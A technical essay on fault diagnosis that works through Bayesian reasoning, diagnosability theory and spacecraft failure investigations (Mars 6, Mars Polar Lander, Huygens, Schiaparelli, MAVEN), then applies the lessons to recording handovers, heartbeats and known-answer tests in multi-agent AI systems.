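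| Explanation | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail | If the result cannot arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 60% | 96.6% | 7.3% | 60% |
| Relay | 30% | 2.5% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Common cause | 10% | 0.8% | 23.2% | 10% |

A passed self-test multiplies the odds of a lander fault against a relay fault by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, raising them from 2:1 to 38:1. But the relay fault remains three times as likely as the common cause whether the test passes or fails, because both have the same entry in the self-test column.

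Repeating the self-test can make the result more reliable if its errors are random. After two fails, the lander's probability drops to 0.4 per cent, but the relay and the common cause are at about 75 and 25 per cent, so the ratio between them is still three to one. If the test is wrong for a lasting reason, such as never exercising the circuit that broke, a second run will repeat the error and provide no new information.

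The last column of the table applies when the result has to travel over a link that is dead under all three explanations, as it would be if the relay could send the result only along with the lander's data. The result is then certain to be missing whichever explanation is true, so the chances stay at 60, 30 and 10. If a healthy relay could have reported by itself, the missing result would be strong evidence against the relay. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the result could have arrived under each explanation before treating its absence as evidence.

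### Whether a fault must eventually show

The theory of discrete-event systems can show whether an ambiguous record would become clear if the system ran for longer. A discrete-event system is a model that moves from state to state through separate events, only some of which an observer can see. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) traces the standard method for checking what the observer can learn back to Sampath and colleagues in 1995.

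Roughly, a fault is *diagnosable* if an observer can always detect it within a bounded number of events after it occurs. More exactly, there must be one number n such that, whenever n more events follow the fault, every run that would look the same to the observer also contains the fault.

A small model of the silent lander fails this test. Each minute, a ground station logs "line" if picture data arrived and "timeout" if none did. A lander fault and a relay fault are both invisible events, and after either one the log reads

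line, line, timeout, timeout, timeout, …

For any n, a relay fault followed by n timeouts looks the same to the station as a run in which the lander failed and the relay did not, so the relay fault is not diagnosable, however long the station waits. The station could still tell that something was wrong, which is a weaker property. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if observers can tell that some fault has occurred, and *isolatable* if they can also tell which type. In the paper's terms, the model is diagnosable but not isolatable.

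To repair it, let the relay send a beacon each minute by a separate path, and let the station log "beacon" or "no beacon" after each line or timeout. A lander fault now produces

timeout, beacon, timeout, beacon, …

and a relay fault produces

timeout, no beacon, timeout, no beacon, …

The logs differ within one minute of the fault, but only if the beacon depends on the suspected part. If the relay sends the beacon only after its receiver has picked up a test tone, a missing beacon suggests that the receiver failed. A beacon that runs off its own battery would keep transmitting after the receiver failed, and the station would again be unable to tell the faults apart.

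Two runs with matching logs are easy to spot in a model this small. Sampath and colleagues' original method builds a *diagnoser*, a second model that tracks every state the system might be in given what the observer has seen. The diagnoser can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Later methods, which take polynomial time, run a copy of the system that can fail alongside a copy that cannot, and allow only moves that keep the two sets of observations the same. If the pair can continue forever after the fault, the fault is not diagnosable.

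The bound on the number of events also matters. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a system whose error always shows up eventually, but may do so only after any number of normal-looking steps. An agent's broken backup tool could behave like this if the orchestrator calls it only when another tool fails. Even a bounded delay may be too long. On Mars 3, a test that took a week would have been useless because the lander's batteries would have been flat by then.

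These checks are easiest to act on at the design stage, when adding a beacon only requires changing a drawing. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, complained that engineers often left diagnosability out of the design and developed the controller separately from the diagnostic equipment. They proposed designing the two together, since the controller's decisions affect which faults an observer can detect.

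### Choosing the next observation

Once several observations could separate the suspects, the question is which to make first. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, measured an investigator's uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each explanation. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and two equally likely suspects make 1 bit. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain. De Kleer and Williams chose the measurement with the lowest expected entropy afterwards, averaging over its possible results.

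In the lander example, the suspects' probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent amount to 1.30 bits of uncertainty. Passing the self-test would leave 0.24 bits, and failing it would leave 1.13. The chance of a pass is 59 per cent, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.59 × 0.24 + 0.41 × 1.13, or about 0.61 bits. The self-test should therefore remove about 0.69 bits.

Suppose the second receiver is equally accurate, so that it detects a working lander 95 per cent of the time and wrongly reports a signal from a dead one 5 per cent of the time. As a first observation, it would remove about 0.62 bits, a little less than the self-test. If the self-test has already failed, the second receiver would still remove about 0.62 bits, while another run of the self-test would remove 0.23 at best. If the self-test has passed, the second receiver would remove only 0.09, and the engineers might reasonably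 stop. De Kleer and Williams suggested stopping when one explanation reaches a threshold such as 90 per cent, or a higher one if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences.

They meant the method to work for any kind of system and tested it on digital circuits, where its choices often agree with common sense. When a chain of four identical components gives the wrong output, the best place to measure is the middle. If the first component is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, measuring just after that component is better.

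Their basic method assumes that all measurements cost the same. When costs differ, an engineer can divide the expected reduction by the cost, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but not always optimal. An exact rule exists for a simpler problem, in which one component has failed and each component has a perfect test. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013; first presented in 1988) shows that the expected cost is lowest when components are tested in increasing order of c/p, the cost of the test divided by the component's probability of failure. To see why, suppose components j and k are next to each other in the order. Testing j first saves the cost of testing k whenever j is the faulty one, an expected saving of pⱼcₖ. Testing k first saves pₖcⱼ. So j should go first if cⱼ/pⱼ is smaller than cₖ/pₖ.

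Kalagnanam and Henrion compared this rule with the habits of experienced motorcycle mechanics. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic checked the idle adjustment first and an air leak third. Both checks took 15 minutes, but by his own estimate the leak was twice as likely to be the cause. His order took an expected 50 minutes, and the rule's order took 32. Across all symptoms and both mechanics, the rule saved 14 per cent on average. One mechanic accepted the new order when the researchers explained it to him, but the other preferred his own because it followed the chain of causes through the engine.

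The most informative observation is not always the most useful one when an investigator has a decision to make. Bernardo proved in 1979 that choosing an experiment for its expected information is a special case of choosing the one with the highest expected usefulness. If engineers would replace the relay whether it failed alone or through a common cause, an observation that separates only those two possibilities will not change the repair. The same observation would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the backup.

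### If the priors are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the chances were 60, 30 and 10. For a unique spacecraft or a new AI system there may be no record of past failures to count, and experts can disagree badly even when there is one. The mechanics in Kalagnanam and Henrion's study disagreed about which parts failed most often, probably because dealers mostly saw new motorcycles and independent garages saw old ones.

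The signature matrix contains no priors, so two identical rows remain identical however likely the investigator thinks the lander fault is. The diagnosability check doesn't use probabilities either. If all the suspects are in one ambiguity group, the evidence cannot separate them, and better priors would not change this.

Where the rows differ, an investigator can vary the priors and see whether the conclusion changes. After a pass in the lander example, the probability that the lander failed stays above 90 per cent for any prior of at least a third. After a fail, even a prior of 90 per cent for the lander, with 7.5 for the relay and 2.5 for the common cause, falls to 32 per cent, while the relay rises to 51. With silence alone, any change in the priors changes the answer by the same amount. Kalagnanam and Henrion checked their own results in a similar way and found that their test order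 kept its advantage until the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

The likelihoods need the same treatment, because the 95 and 5 per cent are also estimates. If a disabled relay passed its self-test 30 per cent of the time, a pass would put the probability that the lander failed at 83 per cent instead of 96.6. Engineers can at least measure how often a disabled relay passes, by disabling a spare one and running the test many times.

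Leaving an explanation out of the table does more damage than a poor prior. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed explanations, so if the true fault is missing, a wrong explanation can end up with a probability near 1. If the list had contained only "transmitter working" and "transmitter failed" when the orbiters' radios went quiet in June 1971, the healthy telemetry would have led to the conclusion that the radio was fine.

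## What a second channel revealed in other spacecraft failures

All the evidence about Mars 3 came through the orbiter. Parts of five later missions also failed or fell silent, but investigators had different evidence. This section compares what survived outside each mission's main data path and what investigators could conclude from it.

### Mars 6: a radio for the descent

The Soviet Union launched four craft to Mars in 1973. Mars 4 and Mars 5 were to orbit the planet and receive signals from the two landers carried by Mars 6 and Mars 7. The main radio on the Mars 3 lander had been designed to start only after touchdown, so Perminov had an extra radio installed on the new landers to transmit once the parachute began to open. After it was installed, someone persuaded the chief designer, Kryukov, that it was a mistake, and he accused Perminov of installing a system with no value.

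All four craft contained many transistors of a type that had begun to fail in tests, because the maker had replaced the gold leads with aluminium ones to save gold. Engineers estimated a 50% chance of completing the flight programme, but the ministry launched anyway. Two months into the flight, Mars 6 stopped sending telemetry, probably because one of these transistors had failed, and controllers received no data on the condition of its systems for the next five months. But the craft kept working. It measured its own position, corrected its course, released its lander and relayed the lander's descent data to Earth.

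The descent data came through the radio that Kryukov had objected to, and showed that the lander was still working under its parachute. No signal ever arrived from the surface, so without that radio nobody could have ruled out an earlier failure, at any time after the lander's release.

The extra radio operated only during the descent. On the surface, the lander was to use its main radio and a different relay, Mars 5, so the descent data could not show whether either worked. Perminov suggests that the lander may have come down on a steep slope, since the site was near a V-shaped valley. He does not say whether Mars 5 could still receive. If it could not, the silence from the surface is not evidence that the lander failed. After touchdown, the lander and the relay were in the same ambiguity group, as on Mars 3.

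### Mars Polar Lander: a probable cause without flight data

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned to face the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. It was not designed to send telemetry during its descent of about five and a half minutes. The first transmission from the surface was due 24 minutes after touchdown but never came.

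The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. With no telemetry, the board did not expect to find a probable cause. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists 33 ways the lander could have failed. The board sorted them by whether the design and testing of each function were robust or fragile, and whether the function had worked during the flight to Mars. It rated seven failures "plausible", 24 "plausible but unsupported" and two "implausible", and warned that these labels were not probabilities.

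The board singled out one of the seven because ground tests had produced strong evidence for it. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, so that the computer could shut off the descent engines. In tests, the legs sprang open hard enough to set off the sensors. The software accepted a signal that lasted for two readings in a row, and most of the false signals lasted that long. The software was supposed to ignore any signal before the final stage of the descent, but it kept the false signal in memory. At 40 metres it began to check for touchdown, and it would have found the stored signal and stopped the engines.

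The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second at that point. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so without engines it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned speed was 2.4. The board thought at least one of the three legs would almost certainly have produced a false signal that the software accepted.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts had included a premature touchdown signal in its analysis of possible faults, but the contractor's description of the software convinced them it would not happen. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that engineers corrected the wiring after a leg-deployment test but did not repeat the full test.

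The board had "little doubt" about the probable cause, but acknowledged that no flight data confirmed it and that other failures remained possible. The tests are strong evidence that the software would have destroyed a lander that descended to 40 metres, but they provide no evidence that this lander got that far. If a small meteoroid had punctured the heatshield, another of the seven plausible failures, the craft would have been lost before the software error could take effect.

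Descent telemetry could have settled this. A fall from 40 metres at those speeds lasts a little over two seconds, so telemetry sampled ten times a second would have included more than 20 readings between engine shutdown and the crash.

From the surface, the lander could transmit directly to Earth in one radio band and to Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter already at Mars, in another. Having two links helped the board assess possible faults in the radio equipment. For example, a failed power amplifier in the direct link could explain why Earth heard nothing from it, but the link through the orbiter would still have worked. Silence on both links made it more likely that the whole lander was lost.

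Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled on the same carrier stage and also fell silent. A failure of the lander to separate from the carrier could explain all three losses, because the probes could not have separated either. The board considered this unlikely, since engineers had tested the firing circuits before launch. It found four plausible causes for the loss of the probes but could not choose between them. One was electrical breakdown at the antenna in the thin Martian air, which resembles the discharge hypothesis for Mars 3. Engineers had analysed the probes' antenna for this risk but never tested it at Martian pressure.

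The search for the lander also produced a false lead. In January 2000, Stanford University reported a faint signal in recordings from its 45-metre antenna, and mission managers resumed sending commands. Radio telescopes in Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and California detected nothing. Further analysis traced the signal to Stanford's own receiver, which shows that a second channel can itself be faulty.

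The project had left out descent telemetry because its rule was to spend nothing on work that did not directly contribute to a safe landing. Senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed. The board called this a defensible decision for the project but "an indefensible programmatic one", because losing the lander without any clues to the cause put later landers at risk. Its first recommendation for the lander planned for 2001 was to add communications during the descent.

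### Huygens: one channel lost and one complete

The European probe Huygens landed on Saturn's moon Titan on 14 January 2005. As with Mars 3, an orbiter recorded the lander's data and sent it to Earth later. But Huygens had two transmitters, known as channels A and B, and the orbiter, NASA's Cassini, had a separate receiver for each.

*Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* (Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues, 2005) reports that every data packet the probe sent on channel B arrived, from the start of the link until three minutes after touchdown. Channel B then continued from the surface for more than an hour. Cassini recovered no data from channel A.

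*One of Huygens' two data routes not working* (Harwood, 2005) quotes Cassini's programme manager, Robert Mitchell, on the day of the landing. Mitchell was sure that channel A had a problem but did not know the cause and did not expect the rest of the playback to reveal it.

Channel B worked, so the fault was not in any part that the two channels shared, such as Cassini's dish antenna or the playback to Earth. That left Huygens's channel A transmitter and Cassini's channel A receiver. Radio telescopes on Earth, including Green Bank in West Virginia and Parkes in Australia, picked up the channel A carrier directly from Huygens. The carrier is the plain radio wave on which a transmitter imposes its data. The transmitter was therefore working, and the fault had to be on Cassini's side.

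Pérez-Ayúcar and colleagues attribute the loss to an error in flight operations. The news site 19FortyFive reports that nobody had programmed the instruction to configure Cassini's channel A receiver, so the receiver could never lock on to the signal. If so, the hardware may have been sound.

The telescopes also saved an experiment to measure Titan's winds from the Doppler shift of the probe's signal, the change in frequency caused by the probe's motion. Channel A had a special oscillator that let scientists measure the shift a thousand times more accurately than on channel B (Lakdawalla, 2005). The telescopes measured the frequency of channel A's carrier from Earth, and researchers used it to reconstruct most of the wind profile. Any instrument data the probe had sent only on channel A was lost.

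Cassini's receivers also sent diagnostic data about their own condition, whether or not a signal was arriving. When no data came from the probe, the equipment sent a packet of its own memory contents instead. Engineers could therefore distinguish a failed receiver from a working one that was getting no signal.

The strength of the received signal was especially informative. The probe's antennas sent out slightly more power in some directions than in others, so the signal rose and fell as the probe turned. From this pattern, Pérez-Ayúcar and colleagues worked out that Huygens turned 24 times one way and then 330 times the other way before landing. The variation stopped at touchdown. The record also showed how the link ended. The signal weakened until errors corrupted the data, recovered for 15 minutes and then weakened again, and Cassini lost the carrier as it sank below Titan's horizon.

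A similar record of carrier strength and receiver health could have settled much of the argument about Mars 3. A strong carrier during the near-black stretch would have meant the lander was still transmitting. A missing carrier with a healthy receiver would have pointed to the lander or its signal path. The orbiter would still have relayed the record, but the record would have included evidence about the orbiter as well as the lander.

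The second channel on the Huygens mission would not have protected it from a receiver fault, because the two systems were identical. In a test in February 2000, the receiver worked well when the signal had no Doppler shift but lost data at the shift engineers expected during the descent. Without a fix, the mission would have lost 80 to 90 per cent of its data. Engineers changed Cassini's route to reduce the shift and warmed the probe before it entered the atmosphere, which altered the rate of the clock that timed its data. They could do this only because they had tested the link five years before it was needed.

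### Schiaparelli: telemetry from inside the computer

Schiaparelli was a European test lander that crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. It transmitted throughout its descent to the Trace Gas Orbiter, the craft that had carried it there. The European Space Agency (ESA) published the inquiry's findings as *ExoMars 2016* (2017), and West East Space reproduces the timeline. All times are in Universal Time:

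1. At 14:45:23, the parachute deployed and Schiaparelli began to swing about 2.5 times a second. Its motion sensor soon reached the highest rate of rotation it could measure, a condition called saturation.
2. While the sensor reported saturation, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at this maximum rate. In reality it was swinging back and forth. The error in its estimated orientation grew to about 165 degrees, as if it were hanging almost upside down.
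3. At 14:46:19, the radar came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software used the wrong orientation to convert this distance into height, and got a negative number.
4. The radar and the motion sensor disagreed for more than five seconds. The software then accepted the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it.
5. At 14:46:49, the software released the parachute, since the calculated height was below the limit for doing so.
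6. The thrusters started at 14:46:51 and stopped three seconds later. The rule for stopping them combined height and speed, and the large negative height satisfied it immediately.
7. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 14:47:28, travelling at roughly 150 metres per second.

The software calculated height by multiplying the radar's measured distance by cos θ, where θ is the beam's angle from straight down. The beam was pointing almost straight down, but the software used a θ of about 165 degrees, whose cosine is −0.97. It therefore converted a measured distance of 4 kilometres into a height of about −3.9 kilometres. The software had no check to reject a height below the ground.

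It did have a check that compared the two instruments, and this check detected the disagreement. But the software did not allow for errors in its own estimate of orientation, so it did not attribute the fault correctly.

Five weeks after the crash, ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reported that the saturation had lasted about one second and that engineers had reproduced the behaviour in simulations. The engineers who accepted the sensor had believed its saturation signal would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had recorded the true figure. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only about 2.5 degrees.

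Telemetry also cleared several parts that investigators might have suspected from the wreckage. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the inquiry found no fault in the parachute hardware, and that the thrusters and radar appeared to work. The fast rotation was also real, not a motion sensor error. The inquiry blamed the way the software handled saturation, poor modelling of the parachute's motion, weak protection against faults, and mistakes in managing suppliers.

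Schiaparelli sent its detailed telemetry to a single orbiter, as Mars 3 had. The investigation went much further than the one into Mars 3 because the telemetry included intermediate results, such as the saturation warning, the estimated orientation and the radar distance, so engineers could find the step where the numbers went wrong. The lander sent this telemetry as it fell, and the orbiter recorded it and relayed it to Earth afterwards. Anything that stayed in the lander's memory was lost in the crash.

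There was also some independent evidence about the orbiter's part. David notes in *Europe's Crash-Landing on Mars* that an older European orbiter, Mars Express, and a radio telescope in India followed the lander's carrier signal too. Their data provided a way to check when the signal ended without relying on the Trace Gas Orbiter.

The telemetry had gaps, including one of 57 seconds during entry, before the parachute opened, when hot gas around the lander blocked its radio. If the sensor had saturated during that gap, engineers would have seen the wrong orientation afterwards but not when the error began. Rotation readings arrived ten times a second, about four for each swing under the parachute, which was enough to show the swinging.

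More telemetry also meant more oddities to explain. The lander's spin had changed unexpectedly during entry. The inquiry suspected that uneven damage to the thermal blankets had caused this, but found no apparent connection between the spin change and the crash.

### MAVEN: a fragment in the recordings

NASA's MAVEN orbiter had studied the Martian atmosphere for more than 11 years and relayed data from rovers. On 6 December 2025 it passed behind Mars, and antennas on Earth picked up no signal when the orbiter was due to reappear. Its last telemetry before the pass had been normal.

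The ground stations had also recorded the raw radio signal with open-loop receivers. A normal receiver tries to lock on to a signal near a predicted frequency, while an open-loop receiver records a range of frequencies that engineers can search later using different assumptions. Engineers found a brief fragment of telemetry in these recordings.

NASA reported in June 2026 that MAVEN had emerged from behind Mars in safe mode, a reduced state that spacecraft enter when they detect a serious problem. It was also rotating unusually fast, which suggested that something had disturbed its orbit. The Space.com article *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy* gives the rate as about 2.7 revolutions per minute. MAVEN did not respond to commands to reboot its computers. A review board concluded that the spin had caused the batteries to drain, which cut off power to the radio.

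The fragment shows that the problem was on the spacecraft, not in the ground network, and that MAVEN still had power when it reappeared. The spin began while Mars was blocking the signal, so the fragment does not show what started it. In June the board was still investigating the root cause, and NASA expected the board's final report later in 2026. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

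### Comparing the missions

| Mission | Evidence beyond the usual data | Phase covered | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars 6 | Extra radio on the lander | Parachute descent | Lander worked under its parachute, and nobody knows why the surface was silent | High for the descent, low for the surface |
| Mars Polar Lander | None from the descent, only tests on the ground | None of the descent | Software probably stopped the engines too early | Board had little doubt, but no flight data |
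| Huygens | Second radio channel, receiver reports and telescopes on Earth | Descent and time on the surface | Channel A failed on Cassini's side | High |
| Schiaparelli | Telemetry that the lander's computer sent during the descent, with two outside checks on the carrier | Entry to impact, with gaps | Software mishandled a saturated motion sensor | High |
| MAVEN | Raw radio recordings on Earth | Brief period after passing behind Mars | Spacecraft was spinning, and its batteries then drained | High for the spin, root cause open in June 2026 |

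Five missions are too few to measure how much a second channel improves an investigation, and they differ in other ways. Schiaparelli's engineers had modern simulations and far more computing power than the Mars 6 team. Some faults are also easier to reproduce than others, so the quality of a verdict depended partly on what engineers could test afterwards. The board investigating Mars Polar Lander reached a confident verdict without any descent data because engineers could test the lander's legs and examine its software. The same board, also without telemetry, could not find a probable cause for the loss of the two small probes.

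The comparison better supports narrower claims about individual faults. Without the telescopes or some other evidence about Huygens's transmitter, silence on channel A could have meant a fault at either end of the link. Without Schiaparelli's telemetry, investigators would have known little more than that it had crashed. These conclusions do not depend on the missions being similar, because each rests only on how a single fault would have looked without that evidence.

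### What a second channel costs

Extra equipment takes up mass that a mission could use for instruments or a safety margin. NASA gives the mass of the Huygens probe as 318 kilograms and that of its support equipment on Cassini as another 30. The second channel accounts for only part of those 30 kilograms, because ESA's description of the support equipment also includes the probe's release mechanism and the cables connecting it to the orbiter. Mars Polar Lander had much less mass to spare. Its rocket could send 565 kilograms to Mars, compared with 950 for the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. At its preliminary design review, the lander had a mass margin of 15 per cent, but the board thought at least 25 per cent would have been prudent.

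Power matters less if the extra channel runs only briefly. A hypothetical 50-watt transmitter would use less than 5 watt-hours during Mars Polar Lander's descent. Running a second transmitter for hours, as Huygens did, uses more energy and leaves a battery-powered lander less time to operate on the surface.

The complexity that a second channel adds is harder to measure. According to JPL, engineers could not switch on Mars Polar Lander's direct-link amplifier during the flight because its radio energy might have set off the explosive devices that separated parts of the craft. The lander also had a backup link through Mars Global Surveyor, but engineers had tested it only in pieces. The orbiter that was meant to relay the lander's data had been lost ten weeks before the landing attempt. For Huygens, the second channel added a second receiver that someone had to remember to configure.

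## Recording an AI system so that its components can be told apart

A second channel is much easier to add to an AI system than to a spacecraft, because a record has no mass and a few lines of code can write it. Developers can still easily leave it out, because an AI system's log often looks complete without it.

In an invented refund system, a customer who paid $90 asks for their money back and receives $900. A retrieval agent looked up the order in a database and reported the amount to an orchestrator, which passed it on to a payment agent. The only log is a summary that the orchestrator, a language model, writes at the end of each run: "Order found. Refund of $900 approved and paid."

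If we assume for now that the payment agent paid the amount it received, either the retrieval agent or the orchestrator could have dropped the decimal point from the price, which the database stores as "90.0". The retrieval agent may have reported $900, or it may have reported $90 and the orchestrator changed it. The summary would be the same either way, so the two faults form an ambiguity group. As with Mars 3, the evidence comes from one of the components that may have failed.

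### How much a fuller trace helps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured what investigators lose when a trace is incomplete. They ran three AI systems on public test tasks, 380 times in total, and 220 runs failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, accounted for 85 failures, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, accounted for 91. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The researchers treated its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. They call the collection TraceElephant.

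A small program placed between each system and its language model collected the traces by copying every request and response and passing them on. The traces therefore include the full input to each step, including the instructions, the earlier messages and anything else the system had put in the prompt. They also include metadata, such as the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code.

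Three people with experience of debugging such systems then labelled each failure with the responsible component and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed. Even experts with the whole trace evidently found some failures hard to attribute.

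Chen and colleagues next asked language models to find the same labels. In their main method, a model could list every step's output and open the input and output of any step. It also had the correct answer to the task, or the results of the software tests.

| What the model could see | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
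| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The loss in accuracy is much greater for steps than for agents. A model can often guess the responsible agent from the agents' roles, but it needs each agent's inputs to find the exact step. Removing the inputs alone reduced step accuracy almost as much as removing both the inputs and the metadata.

Even 30 per cent is low, though the default model in these tests was GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But no model can reliably recover an input that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures from an earlier collection, Who&When, whose logs contain only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of these failures from the logs.

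In one case, missing inputs were restored by rerunning the original system. Inputs restored this way are weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because a language model may respond differently on a second run.

Re-running also gave only a small improvement when the full trace was available. The method replayed a run up to a suspected step, altered the input and watched the next three steps. Accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the faulty agent rose from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent, or about six more steps and two more agents out of 220 cases. Recording the inputs had raised step accuracy by 11 percentage points.

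Agents that interacted with the outside world, such as by browsing the web or editing files, caused about half of the failures. Orchestrators and planners caused between 18 and 29 per cent, depending on the system. An investigator who has only the refund summary might therefore suspect the retrieval agent more than the orchestrator, though this prior would rest on only three systems.

The study's recording program ran between the agents and the language model, so it might not record a tool's reply until the agent's code had put it into a prompt. In the refund system, if that code turned "90.0" into "900", the trace could make the database look like the source of the error, so the tools need their own records too.

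### What to record at each handover

A *handover* is any point where one component passes data to another. The refund run has four: from the database to the retrieval agent, from there to the orchestrator, then to the payment agent, and finally to the company that moves the money. Each item in the record should help an investigator separate suspects that would otherwise look alike:

- **Input received.** This distinguishes an agent that misread a correct message from one that correctly used a wrong message.
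- **Output sent.** If the retrieval agent sent $90, the amount changed somewhere after it.
- **Tool response.** The database's original reply shows whether the retrieval agent had the right data to begin with.
- **Model and prompt version.** If the errors began on the day someone edited the orchestrator's prompt, the edit becomes a suspect. An investigator also needs the versions to replay the run.
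- **Time.** The times show delays and the order of events, such as a payment that went out before the retrieval agent had replied.
- **Run identifier.** The company may process hundreds of refunds at once, and the identifier shows which records belong together. Numbering the handovers within a run also makes a missing record obvious.

Ordinary code should write the record by copying the message exactly, since a language model might summarise it wrongly.

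### Two records of the same message

The sender and the receiver should each record the handover independently. Suppose the retrieval agent's program records what it sends and the orchestrator's program records what it receives. The customer has received $900 instead of the correct $90.

| Sender's record | Receiver's record | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | $90 | The orchestrator, or something after it |
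| $90 | $900 | The link between the two, or a recording error on either side |
| $900 | $900 | The retrieval agent, or the data it received |
| $900 | $90 | The records themselves |

If both records show $90, the correct amount reached the orchestrator. If both show $900, the amount was already wrong when it left the retrieval agent, and the database's reply shows whether the agent misread the price or received a wrong one.

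When the sender's record shows $90 and the receiver's shows $900, the first place to check is the link, including any code that converts the message from one format to another. The change could also have happened in the sender, if it recorded the message before a last formatting step, or in the receiver, if it recorded the message after processing it. If the messages pass through a queue that keeps its own copy, that copy can show whether the change happened before or after the queue.

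In the remaining combination, both records could be accurate only if the link corrected a wrong amount and a later component repeated the mistake. It is more likely that one record is false or that two refunds have the same run identifier.

With only one record, the investigator could rule out fewer possible faults. If it was the receiver's record and it showed $900, the fault could be in the retrieval agent or the link. If it was the sender's record and it showed $90, the fault could be in the link or the orchestrator.

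Missing records need similar care. If the sender recorded a message and the receiver did not, the message may have been lost on the way, or the receiver may have stopped before writing its record.

With records at every handover, the investigator looks for the first wrong value. Suppose the database returned 90.0, the retrieval agent sent 90 and the orchestrator received 90. If the orchestrator then sent 900 and the payment agent received 900, the orchestrator changed the amount. The investigator can also use the last two records to check the earlier assumption that the payment agent paid what it was told to pay.

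This works well for an amount of money, which should pass through the system unchanged, but less well for a message that calls for judgement. If the retrieval agent writes "refund the whole order" and the customer returned only one of ten items, the message may arrive intact and still cause the wrong payment. The records then show what each agent knew, but the investigator needs a definition of responsibility to decide whether the sender should have been clearer or the receiver should have checked.

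TraceElephant did not compare one-sided with two-sided records, so it gives no estimate of how often the second record would help.

### Heartbeats and known-answer tests

Handover records cover only the work the system did. To learn about a component between jobs, an operator can use a *heartbeat*, a short message the component sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the orchestrator sends one every 30 seconds and three in a row fail to arrive, the operator knows within about two minutes that the orchestrator or the heartbeat's path has failed. Each component should send its heartbeats directly to the monitor, because if they all went through the orchestrator, its failure would make every component appear to stop at once.

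A heartbeat shows that a program is running but not that its answers are right. For that, the operator needs a *known-answer test*, a request whose correct result the operator already knows. The refund company could keep a fake order for "90.0" and run three tests:

1. Ask the retrieval agent for the price directly, without going through the orchestrator.
2. Give the orchestrator a prepared message with the amount $90, and check what it sends to a dummy payment agent.
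3. Run the fake order through the whole system, again with the dummy payment agent at the end.

A failure in the first test suggests a fault in the retrieval agent or the database, and a failure in the second suggests one in the orchestrator. If both pass alone but the whole run fails, the fault may be in the link or in how one agent's wording affects the other. None of the tests covers the real payment agent, because the company does not want to send real money to a fake customer.

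Language models do not always give the same answer, so one pass is weak evidence. If a fault affects a random fraction p of requests, n tests will reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 5 per cent of requests, 20 tests have a 64 per cent chance of finding it, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 tests.

As with the relay's self-test, repetition will not help if the test never exercises the fault. An orchestrator that mishandles "90.0" may handle "90.00" correctly every time. The operator therefore needs varied test cases, and past failures are a good source of them. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of three AI systems into types and found that each system kept failing in a few characteristic ways. In RCLAgent, which diagnoses faults in computer services, two types accounted for about 95 per cent of the failures. The percentages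 suggest small samples, perhaps only 19 failures for RCLAgent, but the pattern supports turning each serious failure into a permanent test.

Testing a component after an incident shows how it behaves at the time of the test, but someone may have changed the model or the prompt since the incident. If the company runs the tests every day, it will at least have results from shortly before and after the bad refund.

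### Why a health check can pass while the work fails

Cloud engineers call it a *gray failure* when a component looks healthy but the work it does for others is failing. *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines the term by *differential observability*, meaning that different observers see the same failure differently. AWS's *Detecting gray failures with outlier detection in Amazon CloudWatch Contributor Insights* describes a typical case, in which one user or a small group reports a problem while the service's own monitoring shows no clear impact.

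Heartbeats are best suited to *fail-stop* faults, in which a component works correctly until it stops completely. *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*, a talk abstract from NC State, says that most existing fault-tolerance methods assume this kind of failure, but that many faults in large working systems are not fail-stop.

The refund orchestrator could easily have a gray failure. It might multiply the amount by ten only when the price has one decimal place, and one order in 500 might be stored that way. It would still send its heartbeats on time, answer within a second and report no errors. It would also get 99.8 per cent of refunds right, so a daily average would barely move. The fault would be much clearer from the refund of the customer who received an extra $810 than from the monitoring.

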